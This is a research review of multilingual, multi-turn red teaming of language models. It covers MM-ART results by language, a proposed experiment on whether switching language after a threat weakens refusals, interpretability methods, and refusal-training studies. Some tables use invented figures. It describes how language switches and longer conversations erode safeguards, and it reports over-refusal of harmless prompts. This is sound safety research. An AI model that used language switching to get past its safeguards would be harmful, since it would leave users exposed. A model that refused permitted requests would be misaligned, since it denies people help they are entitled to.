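The largest multilingual safety test with several turns keeps each conversation in one language. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) describes MM-ART, a system built at Amazon that automates red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. An attacking model writes an opening message in English, and the system translates it into the test language. The system then translates the target model's reply back into English so the attacking model can write the next message. This continues for five turns, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the English version of each reply.

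The table shows the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, averaged over six models.

| Language | Conversations with an unsafe reply |
|---|---|
| English | 40.9% |
| Spanish | 44.7% |
| French | 48.5% |
| German | 53.0% |
| Arabic | 59.0% |
| Hindi | 65.8% |
| Japanese | 71.1% |

The absolute rates of unsafe replies depend heavily on the judge. The classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled four to five times fewer replies unsafe, though languages with non-Latin scripts still fared worse. Translation errors seem to matter less. In a check on opening messages, human and machine translations gave rates within 5 percentage points of each other.

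For the four larger models, the share of conversations counted as unsafe rose from 21% after the first turn to 36% after the fifth in English, and from 34% to 62% in Japanese. Singhania and colleagues conclude that models become more vulnerable as conversations go on, but the rise does not show this. A conversation counts as unsafe from its first unsafe reply onwards, so, as in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, more turns raise the share even if the models stay equally careful. With a 21% risk at every turn, the English share would have reached 69% if the turns were independent, though they are not really independent because some conversations are more dangerous than others.

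Five turns added 15 points in English and 28 in Japanese, so the gap between the languages widened as the conversations went on. A single-message test would have underestimated that gap.

Memory seems to vary much less between languages than safety does. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) used the same 354 conversations in ten languages to test how well models recall facts, keep to instructions, stay consistent and track corrections. In text, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate ranged only from about 60% in Vietnamese to 66% in Chinese. This suggests that the extra unsafe replies in Hindi or Japanese do not come mainly from forgetting earlier turns, though the comparison is loose because the models differ from those in MM-ART.

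The same study also varied the earlier turns separately from the last one, though it switched between speech and text rather than between languages. For the two models whose performance fell most when users spoke, replacing the earlier spoken messages with text helped more than replacing the latest one. The form of the earlier turns can evidently affect how well a model uses them later. However, there were usually several earlier messages, so the larger benefit may just reflect the amount of speech replaced.

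The figures Jordan cites on conversations that begin with a refusal also come from MM-ART. About 29% of conversations began this way, and in every case the later requests were in the same language as the refusal. MM-ART translates each message separately and keeps an English copy of the conversation, so it could change language after the refusal, but the researchers did not try this.

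## How to test whether the switch breaks the safety state, and where

To measure how much a language switch weakens a model's safety behaviour, researchers would have to vary the language of the earlier turns, the language of the last message, and whether the earlier turns give the model a reason for caution. Kim and colleagues varied the two languages, but in tasks unrelated to safety. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MTMCS-Bench*, varied the reason for caution but not the language.

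*MTMCS-Bench* tests models on three-message conversations about a picture, and also has text-only versions. In one conversation, about a picture of people near the edge of a cliff, the user asks which part would be best for pushing someone off, and later asks which rocks might give way under weight. A paired conversation opens with a question about safety precautions and then continues in the same way. The question about the rocks is dangerous in the first conversation and sensible in the second, so a difference between the two answers must come from the opening message or the model's reply to it.

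### Eight versions of one conversation

The dog example can follow the same plan, with English as A and Swahili as B. The history consists of the threat and the model's refusal, and the last message is the question about foods that are dangerous to dogs. Researchers would write both parts in both languages, which gives four combinations: AA, BB, AB and BA, where the first letter is the language of the history. They would then run each combination again with a neutral history, in which the user asks how to talk to his neighbour about the barking and the model gives advice.

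Persistence in each combination is the difference that the threat makes:

S(c,q) = refusal rate after the threat − refusal rate after the neutral history

Here c is the language of the history and q the language of the last message. The switch cost is then

switch cost = [S(A,A) + S(B,B) − S(A,B) − S(B,A)] / 2

This is the calculation applied to Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures, with persistence in place of accuracy.

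The neutral history needs as many turns as the threatening one and about the same length, because Jordan found that even a harmless earlier question made models less likely to answer a later one. It also has to change language whenever the threatening history does. If changing language made a model more cautious about any question, or confused it, the same effect would appear in the neutral conversations, and subtracting their results would remove it.

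A third kind of conversation history could include the threat but leave out the model's refusal. Some models may keep refusing mainly because they have just refused, and this version would separate that effect from caution about the user's aim.

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They illustrate a case where the follow-up question is suspicious enough that the model sometimes refuses it even after a neutral history.

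| History | Last message | Refusal after the threat | Refusal after a neutral history | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 90% | 40% | 50 |
| B | B | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| A | B | 45% | 20% | 25 |
| B | A | 80% | 40% | 40 |

switch cost = (50 + 40 − 25 − 40) / 2 = 12.5 points

Refusals fall from 90% in AA to 45% in AB, but only 12.5 of those 45 points are due to the switch. Another 20 points also appear after a neutral history, because the model refuses this question less often in B. The other 12.5 points arise because threats have less effect on questions in B, whatever language the threat is in. (S averages 45 when the last message is in A and 32.5 when it is in B.) A researcher who compared only AA with AB could not separate these three effects and might attribute the whole fall to the switch.

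This figure is an average over the two directions. With two languages, the design cannot measure the effect of each direction separately. The table shows a 25-point drop from A to B and no drop from B to A, but each of those comparisons also changes the language of the last message.

The test also needs many conversations. At the rates in the table, 200 independent conversations in each of the eight cells would give a 95% margin of error of about 8.6 points, much larger than the switch costs of about 2 points estimated for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,700 conversations per cell. Using the same threats and questions in every cell should lower that number, because differences between items would largely cancel out.

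### How a switch cost can appear by mistake

If harmful prompts score lower in low-resource languages, as Aziz and colleagues found, a refusal threshold can make a model seem to have a switch cost when it has none. In the earlier invented example, the threshold is 4.5, the question scores 2 in English and −2 in Swahili, and an English threat adds 3. Suppose a Swahili threat adds only 2, whatever the question's language.

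| Threat | Question | Total score | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 2 + 3 = 5 | Yes |
| Swahili | Swahili | −2 + 2 = 0 | No |
| English | Swahili | −2 + 3 = 1 | No |
| Swahili | English | 2 + 2 = 4 | No |

The formula gives (5 + 0 − 1 − 4) / 2 = 0 for the scores, which is correct, but (100 + 0 − 0 − 0) / 2 = 50 points for the refusal rates. Either weakness in Swahili alone brings the total below the threshold, so adding the second doesn't lower the refusal rate further. The formula therefore shows an effect of mixing languages where there is none.

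Researchers can guard against this by using follow-up questions that range from innocent to suspicious, so that refusal rates do not all sit near 0% or 100%. With open models, they can also use a graded measure of refusal, such as the score that Wang and colleagues calculated from the probability of the reply's first word. Evidence that the switch weakens refusal is much more convincing if it appears on both measures than if it appears only in refusal rates.

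Mistranslations can also distort the result. One of the machine translations that Kim and colleagues checked turned "grounding techniques", which are ways of calming anxiety, into the Spanish for connecting something to the earth electrically. If a mistake like this occurs only in the last message, it affects two cells on opposite sides of the formula and largely cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the same mistake is also in the history, because the two turns then match when both are in Spanish but not when one is in English.

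Even a perfect translation removes words that the threat and the question would otherwise share. When the whole conversation is in English, both contain the word "dog", so the model can connect them by matching words. After a switch, it has to connect "dog" with *mbwa*. Researchers could add English conversations in which the question avoids every important word in the threat. If persistence falls as much in these conversations as it does after a switch, the loss comes from having no words in common.

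A practical way to check whether poor translation explains a result is to repeat the analysis using only the requests that independent judges say kept their meaning and harmful intent. When Nawal and colleagues did this for Igbo, the rise in how often models fetched a web page for a harmful request shrank from 27.5 points to 23.3, so poor translation explained little of it.

The judge can also be less reliable in some languages. Native speakers agreed with Nawal and colleagues' main judge, GPT-4o, on 85% of replies in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. Errors that depend on the reply's language would cancel out if every model replied in the language of the last message, but Claude Opus 4.5 often does not. Translating all replies into English before judging them is a useful check. When Nawal and colleagues did this, requiring replies in the page's language still increased harmful answers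 by 6.0 points, compared with 7.1 without translation.

A judge for this experiment also needs the threat as context, since a list of foods is harmful only after such a threat. A language model judge that reads the switched conversation may itself fail to connect the threat with the reply. It would be safer to show the judge an English version of every conversation, or to ask only whether the reply names foods that would harm a dog.

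Replies should have more than two possible labels. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, distinguishes replies that actually handle a risk from "incidental non-assistance", where a reply is harmless only because it is incoherent, irrelevant or in the wrong language. The distinction matters most for small models. In the four small models that Nawal and colleagues checked, real refusals made up an even smaller share of harmless replies in Igbo and Swahili (17.9%) than in Chinese and Hindi.

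Researchers should run the eight cells twice, once letting the model choose its reply language and once fixing it, because the reply language can itself affect performance. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models short tasks in which the instruction, the text it concerned and the required reply could each be in English, Spanish or Chinese. Average success varied by 11.3 points with the language of the reply, 2.9 points with the language of the text and 1.8 points with the language of the instruction.

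The test should also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. The neutral conversations already do this for questions about dogs. Adding an unrelated request after the threat, such as one for a pasta recipe, would show whether the model has become cautious only about the dog or about everything the user asks.

### Finding the step that fails

If the behavioural experiment finds a switch cost, the model may be failing to retrieve the threat, combine it with the question, decide to refuse or write the refusal. Poor encoding of the threat weakens persistence with or without a switch, because later messages cannot change how the threat was encoded. It can add to the measured switch cost only through a threshold, as in the example above.

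Most of the tests below need access to a model's activations, so outside researchers could run them only on open models.

**Encoding.** A probe can test whether the model represents the threat clearly in both languages. Researchers would train it on English messages, at the last token of the threat, and then test it on Swahili ones. The harmless examples have to resemble the threats, for instance "I'm afraid someone is going to poison that dog", because Balani and Panda found that probes that seemed excellent in low-resource languages did much worse when the harmless examples looked like harmful ones.

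They also checked whether length alone could separate their prompts. A classifier given only the number of tokens had an AUC of 0.688 on the easy set and 0.534, close to chance, on the look-alikes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe worked best at layer 13 on the easy set but at layer 23 on the look-alikes, so a researcher who chose the layer using easy examples would choose the wrong one for the look-alikes.

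A second probe would test whether the model retrieves the threat, by looking for it in the model's vectors at the end of the last message. Researchers would train the probe to tell threatening histories from neutral ones in conversations entirely in English or entirely in Swahili, then test it on switched conversations. The last message is the same after both histories, so the probe can succeed only if information from the history has reached those vectors. If the probe works on new one-language conversations but not on switched ones, the information has become weaker or changed form.

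Recall questions are a simpler check that also works on closed models. Researchers can ask the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, what the user had planned to do to the dog. Liu and colleagues used a multiple-choice version with four descriptions of the user's aim: the harmful one, the harmless one and two plausible but wrong ones. They scored these answers separately from the model's behaviour in the conversation.

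A correct answer shows that the model can retrieve the threat when a question points to it, which is easier than retrieving it unprompted. The model may also answer wrongly only because it understands the language poorly. Nawal and colleagues asked four small models to write English summaries of harmful requests and label their intent. The models recovered 99.2% of the goals when the requests were in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% when they were in the four lower-resource languages.

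Activation patching can show whether the model uses the information. Researchers would take vectors from an English conversation that the model refuses to continue, copy them into the switched conversation, and see whether the refusal returns. The right token to patch depends on the layer. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying the vector at the number changed the answer most often around layers 14 and 15 and had no effect by layer 20. By then the information had moved to the last token. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the same movement from an earlier word to the last token in a different task.

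Thavarasa and Sukumar also tested what a vector carries. In some prompts they swapped the rule, so that a number above 5 called for "cat". A vector copied from one of these prompts would then lead to one answer if it carried whether the number was above 5, and to the other if it carried the correct word. When they copied vectors at layers 20 to 22, the model's answer matched the size of the number. From layer 23, it matched the word. The pattern was similar in three models and six languages, including Tamil and Sinhala, although each prompt was in one language apart from the answer words.

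The dog example could use the same idea. One source conversation would contain the threat but end with a request for a pasta recipe, which the model answers. Another would contain no threat but end with the model refusing to help forge banknotes. If vectors from the pasta conversation restore the refusal in the switched conversation, they carry information about the threat. If only vectors from the banknote conversation restore it, they carry a decision to refuse. Researchers would first have to check that a probe can still detect the threat when the user asks about pasta.

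*Can you map it to English?* (2025), a study of multilingual reasoning, used a related control, which was to copy vectors from unrelated English questions that happened to have the same answer. When these worked as well as vectors from a translation of the question, the success of the translation vectors was not evidence of a shared meaning.

Researchers can test attention more directly by replacing either the keys or the values stored for the English history with those from its Swahili translation. If replacing only the keys brings the refusal back, attention from the Swahili question was failing to reach the English threat. If the refusal returns when only the values are replaced, attention was reaching the threat, but the information it retrieved had little effect. Replacing both would just recreate the all-Swahili conversation.

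*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) shows that such replacements can work, at least between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. The paper also extends the replacement gradually from the start of the text and tracks how the predictions change. Doing the same in the dog example could show which part of the history the model depends on.

**Combining.** The model could retrieve the threat and still treat the question about foods as innocent. To test this, researchers could measure how far the last message extends along the harmfulness direction, h, in four conversations that cross a threat or neutral history with a question about dog food or pasta:

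combination = h(threat, dog) − h(threat, pasta) − h(neutral, dog) + h(neutral, pasta)

This sum cancels out any tendency of the threat to make everything after it look slightly worse, and any suspicion the question about dogs raises on its own. A positive result means the model represents the threat and the question as more harmful together than their separate effects would suggest. If this value shrinks after a switch while the threat remains readable, the model is probably failing to combine them. Asking the model what the user wants the list for would test the same step through its written answer.

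**Deciding.** If the model represents the Swahili question as harmful after the threat but still answers it, adding more of the harmfulness signal would show how far it is from refusing. Aziz and colleagues increased the signal in small steps and found that Qwen2.5-7B needed more of it to reach its highest refusal rate in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Researchers could find the strength needed in each of the four language combinations and apply the switch-cost formula with its signs reversed, since a model that needs a stronger signal is less cautious.

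The signal has to be added at an early enough layer and at every generated token. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, doing this at layer 8 made Sarvam-30B refuse 93% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, compared with 29% at layer 14. If the signal failed to restore refusals at layer 14, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model could no longer decide to refuse.

Adding the signal could restore refusals whether the model failed to encode, retrieve or combine the threat, because the signal supplies what any of those steps should have produced. Restored refusals alone therefore don't show which step failed. If a strong enough signal doesn't restore them, the problem is more likely to be in deciding or writing.

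**Writing.** Researchers can set the reply's language to test whether a model refuses less often when it has to write in Swahili. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, of the answers that became harmful when models had to use the page's language, 52% had been refusals when the models had to use English. But the instruction to use the page's language may also have affected steps before writing.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests a way to change the language of a reply without changing the prompt. It used patching to find attention heads that carry the identity of the output language. In an 8-billion-parameter model, largely the same heads did this for French, German, Italian and Spanish. Changing only those heads' outputs could switch a reply from Swahili to English. Nobody has shown that this would work for Swahili or that it would leave the decision to refuse unaffected.

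### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the test results to expect in a switched conversation if the loss occurs mainly at one step. The last row gives the rival prediction that the switch adds no loss.

| Where the loss occurs | Probes | Recall questions | Adding the harmfulness signal | Replying in English instead of Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The threat is hard to read even where the user makes it, with or without a switch | Poor answers about the threat | Refusals return | Little change |
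| Retrieving | The threat is clear where the user makes it but faint at the last message | Answers may be good, since the question points to the threat | Refusals return | Little change |
| Combining | The threat is clear at the last message, but the question does not look harmful | The model states the threat but misjudges why the user is asking | Refusals return | Little change |
| Deciding | The question looks harmful, but there is little signal along the refusal direction | Good answers | Refusals need a stronger signal than in one-language conversations | Little change |
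| Writing | The refusal direction is active, but the reply does not refuse | Good answers | Little change | Refusals return |
| Nowhere | The same as one-language conversations predict | The same | The same strength is enough | Any change is as large without a switch |

Real results are unlikely to fit neatly into one row. A slightly weaker threat signal and a slightly higher threshold could together cause a loss that neither would cause alone. The boundary between deciding and writing is also uncertain, because refusal in Sarvam-30B seems to build up as the model writes.

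### What a probe can miss

A probe may fail because it is applied at the wrong token. Doda (2026), cited by Balani and Panda, found that probes at the final token of a prompt can miss evidence of danger that is readable at earlier tokens. Researchers should therefore test several positions in the last message before concluding that information about the threat never reached it.

Languages also differ in how many tokens they need to say the same thing. In Balani and Panda's test, Qwen2.5-7B used 1.07 tokens of Mandarin for each word of the English original, but 5.16 of Amharic and 8.19 of Telugu. The same threat can therefore be spread over many more tokens in one language than in another. A probe that reads a single token might then detect less of the threat, and one that averages over the whole message might dilute it.

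The vectors also shift with the language of the text, which can make a probe less accurate even when the threat is just as clear. Oppong and colleagues centred the vectors before testing an English-trained probe on other languages. For switched conversations, researchers can use the neutral histories to do this. They can subtract the average vector for neutral English-to-Swahili conversations from the vectors for threatening ones, and do the same for each other language combination. The resulting vectors should mostly reflect the threat.

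If a probe finds the threat, ablation can test whether the model uses it. If it does, removing the direction that the probe reads should reduce refusals much more after the threat than after the neutral history. If refusals fall by a similar amount after both, the ablation may only have weakened refusal in general.

### What patching can get wrong

Patching normally copies a vector from one position in a text to the matching position in another, but an English threat and its Swahili translation seldom have the same number of tokens. Researchers can instead patch at positions that exist in both texts, such as the marker at the end of the user's turn. They can also copy the vector at the last token of a particular word, as Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues did in *When Meanings Meet* (2026) when they replaced one noun with another during translation. Swapping keys without values is harder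 because each key has to be paired with a value, so researchers might have to restrict that test to translations with the same number of tokens as the original.

Copying too little can also hide a real effect. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) patched the word that named the concept at every layer from a chosen point onwards, because patching the last token at only one layer did not let the information spread. Testing a threat may similarly require patching several words and layers.

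Stored keys and values can contain information about earlier text as well as the words they belong to. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a test set for reusing stored text, kept only the keys and values for a passage that had followed a person's name, yet models could occasionally reproduce the name. In the dog example, the keys and values of the model's refusal probably carry information about the threat before it. Removing only the threat's keys and values would leave that information in place, and copying the refusal's keys and values would copy some of it too.

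A more basic worry is that patching can put a model into a state that no real text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose that all natural vectors of some kind lie within a distance r of a centre. Take one vector at the far right of the circle and another at the very top, and combine the horizontal position of the first with the vertical position of the second. The distance of the new vector from the centre is

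√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

so it lies well outside the circle, although both of its parts came from natural vectors. This is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the difference. But it can also activate parts of the network that play no role in normal use, and these might produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily researchers could notice when an intervention succeeds through the wrong mechanism. They added hidden pathways to four language models, designed to stay inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test. They then ran 1.4 million interventions and counted a success as false if it disappeared when they switched the pathways off. Measuring how far a patched vector lay from natural ones did not reliably identify the false successes, and on one task it did worse than chance in every model.

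For a better check, Liu and Chen patched the model, then limited the activity of its later parts to the range seen in natural runs and measured how much of the decision survived. This caught most false successes when individual units behaved unusually, but was much less reliable when only the combination of units was unusual.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity that the check could detect. The main exception was a method that searches for a direction to produce the desired answer. About 30% of that method's successes on one task in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to depend on such activity. Copying whole vectors from real conversations is therefore probably safer than training a method to find whatever restores the refusal.

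Thavarasa and Sukumar found that a learned direction that switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly had practically no effect on a new pair of words. Similarly, a direction that restores refusals about poisoning dogs should have to work for threats about other subjects before anyone describes it as the model's memory of a threat.

Judging success by the first token can also mislead. Körner and colleagues judged complete words because "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. An apparent refusal that begins "I'm sorry" could likewise go on to list dangerous foods. *Weight Patching* (2026) warns that single-token measures are often too narrow to show whether a model has formed and kept a state that an instruction should produce.

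Körner and colleagues read the translations and found that some apparent improvements came from a change in the model's behaviour rather than its ability. For example, the model had tended to copy the French word *coin* ("corner") into English unchanged, and patching could make it translate such words instead. Similarly, a patch that restores refusals might only make the model refuse more requests of every kind. Applying the same patch after a neutral history would show whether it does.

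### If the switch adds no loss

The rival prediction is that a threat keeps its effect when the language changes, apart from the model's weaknesses in each language, so S(A,B) + S(B,A) would equal S(A,A) + S(B,B). Existing evidence makes this a serious possibility. Kim and colleagues' results imply that switching languages reduces performance on ordinary tasks little or not at all, and Nawal and colleagues found that an English safety rule restrained models better than a translated one when the request was in another language.

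In tasks used by Zhan and colleagues, models got the meaning right 92.0% of the time when the instruction, text and reply were all in the same language. This fell to 89.0% when only the text was in a different language, which resembles a user switching languages and getting a reply in the new one. It fell to 90.9% when only the instruction differed, which resembles a model replying in the earlier language after the user switches. Each language appeared equally often in each role, so the mismatch caused these falls of 3.0 and 1.1 points.

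Having all three in different languages (87.8%) was hardly worse than having only the reply in a different one (88.0%), so problems did not simply add up with each extra mismatch. But these were short, harmless tasks in a single prompt, and all three languages have plenty of training text. The results suggest that a mismatch slightly reduces understanding, but not that it has no effect on safety.

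Researchers should decide beforehand how large a switch cost they would consider negligible, say 3 points, and accept the rival prediction only if the whole confidence interval lies between −3 and 3. Failing to find a statistically reliable switch cost is not enough, because the experiment might have been too small to detect one. The lower limit matters because the switch cost could be negative, since a model might treat a change of language just after a refusal as an attempt to get around the refusal and become more careful.

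Changing languages could still be unsafe even if the switch itself had no effect on refusals. In the worked example, removing the 12.5-point drop due to the switch would raise the refusal rate in the AB conversation from 45% to 57.5%, still far below the 90% in AA, because the model is less cautious in B.

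## Training for safety that holds across languages

Training could help a model stay careful after a language switch by strengthening refusals in languages where they are weak, or by teaching the model to carry caution from one turn to the next. Nearly all published work on multilingual refusal training attempts only the first, using single messages.

### Why refusal training transfers only in part

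Developers usually teach refusals by one of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model requests with the replies it should give, and adjust its weights to make those replies more likely. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they show it two replies to each request, a preferred reply a and a rejected reply b, and minimise

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b))])

Here p is the probability that the model now gives a reply, p₀ is that probability before training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

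Both methods change weights that the model uses for every language, so training on English refusals also affects Swahili. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, estimate the effect using gradients. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. If g_en and g_sw are the gradients for English and Swahili refusals, a small training step of size η on English gives

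change in Swahili loss ≈ −η(g_en · g_sw)

Suppose a model has only three weights, with invented gradients of (3, 1, 0) for English and (1, 0, 2) for Swahili. With learning rate η, a step on English examples lowers the English loss by about 10η and the Swahili loss by about 3η, while a step on Swahili examples lowers the Swahili loss by about 5η. English training helps Swahili through the first weight, which matters in both languages, but leaves the third unchanged.

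The formula holds only for small steps. Miao and colleagues support it by showing that harmful prompts shift certain shared parts of a model in similar ways in English and other languages. This evidence is indirect because they compared activations rather than gradients.

### English-only training against twelve languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested transfer in 12 European languages. The researchers started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. They then used DPO to restore refusals, and the preferred response was always a refusal in the language of the prompt. The table shows the share of harmful test prompts that still drew harmful replies. The researchers class Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource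 and the other six as high-resource.

| Training set | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new training | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
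| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

English-only training clearly failed to make the larger model safe in some other languages. Harmful replies remained at 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 0.05% in English. The smaller model does not show this failure. The paper's text calls the twelve-language set the best for both models, but in the 8B model it left more harmful replies in low-resource languages than English-only training did.

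The twelve-language set was also twelve times as large as the English one, so its advantage in the 70B model may come partly from the extra data.

The language of the replies may explain why English-only training seemed to work better in the smaller model. After that training, the 70B model almost always replied in the language of the prompt, while the 8B model did so for only about half of the prompts in low-resource languages. If many of the 8B model's other replies were in English, it could have used the refusals it had learned in English.

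Krasnodębska and colleagues state that enforcing the reply language can reduce safety in smaller models, such as the 8B model, but they report no experiment that varies only whether the reply language is enforced. Their separate single-language training runs provide some correlational evidence. The next table averages the 8B model's results over the six low-resource languages.

| Language of the training data | Replies in the language of the prompt | Harmful replies |
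|---|---|---|
| German | 13% | 7.7% |
| French | 16% | 3.5% |
| Spanish | 44% | 11.8% |
| English | 49% | 3.3% |
| Portuguese | 77% | 16.9% |
| Italian | 83% | 14.5% |

Among training languages other than English, those that kept the model replying in the language of the prompt generally led to more harmful replies. Lithuanian was an exception. After training on it, the model answered only 5% of Polish prompts in Polish, yet 20% of its replies to Polish prompts were harmful. Still, Nawal and colleagues also found more harmful answers when models had to use a language other than English. A developer who wants a model to reply safely in Swahili when users switch to it probably needs to train it on refusals written in Swahili.

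Transfer was often better between related languages. Training the 8B model on Spanish left harmful replies at 1.9% in Portuguese, and training on Portuguese left 2.1% in Spanish but 26.1% in Latvian. Training on either Polish or Czech also helped in the other. But relatedness doesn't explain all the results. English training left 2.4% in Czech, compared with 5.6% after Polish training, and training on Lithuanian still left 13.8% in Latvian, its close relative.

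All the preferred replies in the training data were refusals, and the researchers did not test harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a general tendency to refuse.

### Finding the parts that languages share

If transfer depends on shared parts of the model, training those parts should be especially effective. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for them in the attention layers. They use "neuron" for a single row or column of the weight matrices there. For each language, they switched off one neuron at a time and measured how far the model's output moved, first on 802 harmful prompts with refusals and then on 1,000 ordinary requests. They listed the top 3% of neurons in each layer for both kinds of prompt. A language's safety neurons are those on the harmful list but not on the ordinary one:

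safety neurons = top 3% on harmful prompts − top 3% on ordinary prompts

The shared safety neurons are those in both English's set and the other language's set. More than 90% of the neurons on one list were also on the other, so a language's safety neurons make up less than 0.3% of the total.

Miao and colleagues looked for connections instead of separate neurons. They studied units in the feed-forward layers, which process one token at a time, and again kept those that mattered more for refusals than for ordinary replies. They then linked two units in adjacent layers if both tended to be active on harmful prompts, or if changing the first unit clearly changed the second. These links form a language's safety pathways, and those also found in English are its shared pathways.

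Both teams disabled the shared parts and tested the models on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages. For comparison, they also disabled equal numbers of randomly chosen parts. The table shows the share of harmful replies, averaged over languages other than English.

| Parts disabled | Model | Before | Random parts | Shared parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 23.1% | 34.0% |
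| Neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1% | 36.5% | 40.7% |
| Pathways | Qwen3-8B | 43.9% | 44.1% | 79.0% |
| Pathways | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 41.1% | 53.7% |

The shared neurons evidently contribute to refusals in several languages. In Llama, disabling them raised harmful replies by 6 points on average, while disabling all of a language's safety neurons raised them by 36. Zhang and colleagues describe the damage in the two cases as comparable, but their results don't support this. Neurons outside the shared set may matter a great deal, although disabling all the safety neurons also removes more of the model.

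They also argue that less safe languages have fewer safety neurons, but this claim is hard to reconcile with their published overlaps. In Llama, the two lists overlap by 94.8% in English and 91.0% in Bengali. If the lists are equally long, removing the overlap leaves 5.2% of the English list and 9.0% of the Bengali list as safety neurons, so Bengali should have more.

### Training only those parts

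Each team then trained only the parts it had identified for English, using English refusals and their translations. This changed 0.51% to 0.57% of the weights in the neuron study and 0.46% to 0.71% in the pathway study. In a separate run, each team trained the same number of randomly chosen parts on the same data. The table shows harmful replies on MultiJail, with English included in the averages.

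| Parts trained | Model | Before | Random parts | English safety parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Neurons | Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 19.5% | 8.8% |
| Neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Pathways | Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Pathways | Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% |
| Pathways | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% |

Training the selected parts worked better than training random ones in every case. In Llama, however, training random pathways gave 85% of the improvement from training selected ones, so the multilingual data probably mattered more than the choice of parts. Methods that don't locate parts can also do well. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes one such method, multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO), which trains a model to separate safe from unsafe replies as strongly in other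 languages as in a dominant one. In Miao and colleagues' comparison on Llama, 6.2% of replies were harmful after MPO, compared with 5.3% after training shared neurons and 4.6% after training pathways.

Training only a few of a model's weights seems to protect its other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights, its score on a multilingual mathematics test fell from 54.7 to 23.9. When they trained only the safety neurons, the score was 55.5.

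Training on English data alone had inconsistent effects. It raised Gemma's rate of harmful replies on MultiJail from 10.9% to 23.5% in the neuron study but lowered it from 12.3% to 3.9% in the pathway study. Adding translations gave better results in both studies, but it also added examples, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one by Krasnodębska and colleagues.

A model can become safer in a language without being trained on refusals in that language. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama without Bengali, and its harmful replies in Bengali fell from 66% to 13% on one test and from 73% to 15% on another. When Miao and colleagues trained Gemma, leaving out five languages one at a time, harmful replies in the omitted language fell on average from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. This is good evidence that refusal training can transfer between languages, but both studies tested only single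 messages, each in one language.

### What happens to harmless requests

A model can avoid harmful replies by refusing harmless requests too. Miao and colleagues tested for this with XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Pathway training lowered refusals of these prompts from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but raised them from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen, or from 4 prompts to 14. On ordinary multilingual knowledge questions, refusals stayed below 0.6% in all three models. The paper doesn't break down the XSTest results by language, so refusals of such prompts could still have increased in some languages.

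Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested this trade-off in many more languages. They replaced the harmful terms in English prompts with blanks, translated the templates, and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms to create closely matched pairs of prompts. They trained several models on data in 44 languages and tested them on prompts in up to 60.

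Supervised fine-tuning cut Olmo-3-7B's harmful replies on one test from 21.5% to 4.3%, but raised its refusals of the harmless counterparts from 2.7% to 28.4%. DPO then lowered those refusals to 19.8%. After both stages, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful replies fell from 15.9% to 2.0% and its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%, but its score on a mathematics test fell from 84.0 to 68.5. Human reviewers agreed that only 65% of the supposedly harmless prompts were harmless, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable.

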